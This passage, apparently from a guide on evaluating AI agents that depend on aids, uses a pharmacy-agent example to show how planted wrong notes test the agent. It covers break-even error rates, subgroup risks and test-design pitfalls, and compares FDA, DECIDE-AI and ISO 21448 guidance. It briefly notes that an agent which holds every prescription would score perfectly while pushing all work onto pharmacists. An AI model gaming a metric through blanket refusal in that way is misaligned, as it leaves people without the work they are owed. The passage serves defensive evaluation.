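The tasks must also be independent. Asking 30 questions about each of ten patients gives 300 answers, but one confusing record could affect all 30 answers about that patient. The bound may then be much too optimistic. The solution is to include more patients rather than ask more questions about each one.

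If every note in the test was false, the bound applies to the override rate. If that bound is 1% and the program is wrong 10% of the time, wrong notes should break at most about 0.1% of the tasks the agent can do alone. This assumes that the false notes in the test were as convincing as the wrong notes the program produces in use.

### Estimate the effect in daily use

Predicting an agent's accuracy in daily use also requires knowing how often its aid is wrong. Suppose the pharmacy agent makes the right decision 70% of the time alone, 90% with a right note and 35% with a wrong one. If *w* is the share of notes that are wrong, then:

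*accuracy with notes = 90% × (1 − w) + 35% × w*

The agent is equally accurate with and without the notes when this equals 70%, which happens when *w* is 20 ÷ 55, or about 36%. So the program could be wrong on more than a third of prescriptions without lowering the agent's accuracy.

With 10% of the notes wrong, accuracy is 84.5%. Out of 100 prescriptions, the agent makes 9 errors on the 90 with right notes and 6.5 on the 10 with wrong notes. So 42% of the remaining errors occur on prescriptions with wrong notes, although only 10% of the notes are wrong. If wrong notes never correct a mistake, the agent would have made about 3 of those 6.5 errors without any note, and the wrong notes caused the other 3.5 or so.

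The pharmacy has to measure the 10% error rate itself, since the supplier's figure may come from different patients. If pharmacists check 300 notes and find 30 wrong, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. That range is well below 36%, so more checking wouldn't change the decision if all errors did equal harm.

In a pharmacy, breaking a task and repairing one don't matter equally. Suppose breaking a task does *k* times as much harm as repairing one does good, and that right notes only repair tasks and wrong notes only break them. The harm from the notes then equals the good when *w*, the share of notes that are wrong, is 20 ÷ (20 + 35*k*).

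| Harm from a broken task, compared with the benefit of a repaired one | Share of wrong notes at which the aid breaks even |
|---|---|
| Equal | 36% |
| Twice as much | 22% |
| Five times as much | 10% |
| Ten times as much | 5% |

At five times the harm, an error rate range of 7% to 14% is too wide to tell whether the notes do more good than harm, so the pharmacy would need to check more of them. At ten times, the notes do more harm than good across that entire range, even though they raise accuracy by more than 10 points.

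An average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the notes are dangerous. Suppose a tenth of the prescriptions are for patients who transferred from another hospital, with allergies listed in scanned letters that the program reads badly. If 55% of the notes are wrong for these patients and 5% for everyone else, the overall rate is still 10%. But the agent's accuracy is about 60% for the transferred patients and 87% for the rest, compared with 70% without notes. Turning the notes off for transferred patients would raise overall accuracy from 84.5% to 85.5%.

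That calculation assumes the agent working alone is also right 70% of the time for transferred patients. It might do worse if it can't read the letters either, so the developer should measure unaided accuracy separately for each group. Errors can also cluster in time. A failed update might make every note wrong for one afternoon, and an agent that checks one note against another would find that they agree.

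### Ways the test itself can mislead

Testing an agent with only implausible errors makes it look safer than it is. In the search tests by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted plausible planted answers five times as often as unrelated ones.

A test in which the tool is always wrong can exaggerate the harm, because the agent has no chance to find better evidence. It can also understate the harm in a long session, where the agent may notice the pattern and stop trusting the tool, which is less likely when the tool is usually right. A better design tests single errors among correct results as well as complete failure.

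Permanently broken tools can also produce a warning system that is useless when tools fail only occasionally. *Don't Blindly Trust It* describes a simple statistical model trained to predict from an agent's first search whether the run would fail. With evidence that was consistently right or consistently wrong, the model scored 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches worked, the score fell to 0.52.

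Scoring only the final answer misses problems that matter in practice. An agent that follows a true note and approves a safe drug without opening the record gets the same score as one that checked the record. Scoring only the worst error, approving a dangerous drug, is no better, because an agent that holds every prescription gets a perfect score while leaving all the work to the pharmacists.

Developers can also fool themselves by adjusting a prompt until the agent passes. After the gain from their reworded notes failed to replicate, Liu and Gao compared further remedies on a separate set of functions, committed to one, and tested it once on functions they had not used before. This took one more dataset and a few days.

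### Retest after every remedy

A remedy that reduces the harm from wrong notes can also make the agent ignore right ones. Suppose a new instruction raises the pharmacy agent's accuracy from 35% to 55% when a note is wrong but lowers it from 90% to 86% when a note is right. If 10% of the notes are wrong, overall accuracy falls from 84.5% to 82.9%. The instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the notes were wrong.

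The instruction may still be worth adding. If a broken task does five times as much harm as a repaired one does good, the original notes are barely worth using. Per 100 prescriptions, they repair 18 tasks and break 3.5, for a net benefit of 18 − (5 × 3.5) = 0.5. With the instruction, they repair 14.4 and break 1.5, for a net benefit of 14.4 − (5 × 1.5) = 6.9. The developer has to test the instruction on both right and wrong notes to see this tradeoff.

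The retest should also include runs without the aid, to show how well the agent performs when a filter rejects a note. Changing the model, the prompt or the program that writes the notes is also a reason to repeat the test, because any of these changes can affect how the agent uses its aid.

### What existing guidance asks for

Official guidance already covers parts of this procedure, mainly for people who use software. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for the first small studies of medical AI on real patients. 151 experts from 18 countries took part in agreeing on the items.

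Under the checklist, researchers should explain how they defined and identified significant errors, and report how often errors occurred, their apparent causes and whether anyone could correct them. They should also report when users disagreed with the AI or changed their minds because of it. Other items cover changes to the system during the study and how users' performance changed with experience.

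These items would reveal some induced errors, but DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional. Vasey and colleagues argue that early studies are usually too small to show whether an AI system improves care, and that researchers can often estimate unaided performance from earlier data. Earlier data can give a reasonable estimate of the average, but it can't identify induced errors because it can't show which patients in the new study the same doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the AI. The checklist is also a guide to reporting, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it doesn't show that a study used good methods.

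The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, discusses automation bias in its guidance on decision support software. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article from the law firm Cooley. The guidance interprets a 2016 law that exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria.

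Under the fourth criterion, health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA warns that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and that it increases when a decision is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet this criterion. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports the claim about urgency, since participants relied more on the AI under a countdown but did not overturn correct judgements more often.

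The guidance also recommends that software tell the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, which would help with incomplete notes. But on testing, it says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, and it doesn't describe a test with planted errors. Its recommendations aren't binding, and they were designed for software that advises professionals, not for programs that write notes for AI agents. Software that fails a criterion remains a medical device and may face other requirements.

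Car makers have a closer equivalent in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, also known as ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise because a system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. One of its examples is a system that fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. A robot that follows a coloured mask to the wrong object would fit this description, since the detector, the software and the arm could all be working as designed.

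The standard's term for the circumstances that set off such behaviour is "triggering conditions", and its examples of testing include deliberately introducing them, as planting a false note does. ISO also asks developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, consider hazardous situations they haven't yet identified, and monitor incidents after release. A planted-error test covers only known dangers, so the pharmacy would still need to check a sample of notes and decisions after deployment.

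In one of the standard's examples, a driving system steers wrongly and the camera that should detect an inattentive driver fails to do so. Harm occurs only if both happen while the driver isn't paying attention. Similarly, a wrong allergy note does no damage if the agent checks the record, so the pharmacy should test cases in which the note is wrong and the record is also hard to read.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so using it for language models is an analogy. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover notes that an attacker has falsified. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

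### Choose what to do with the aid

A developer's options for an aid are similar to ISO's remedies for vehicles, which include modifying a system, restricting what it does and handing control to someone else. Verification is useful only if it relies on evidence that doesn't share the aid's errors, such as the patient's original record. If the results support more than one decision, the developer should give the most weight to the most harmful error. A good average doesn't justify deployment if the test was too small to rule out an unacceptable rate of that error.

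| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The aid is wrong less often than the break-even rate after weighting for harm, and the upper bound on the costliest error is acceptable | Deploy, and keep checking a sample of results |
| The aid helps overall but does harm in a group of tasks that the system can recognise in advance | Restrict the aid to the other tasks |
| The agent follows wrong aids, but a separate check catches them and a retest shows little loss with correct aids | Add verification before the agent acts |
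| The agent does as well alone, or the costliest error remains too common after restrictions and checks | Withdraw the aid |
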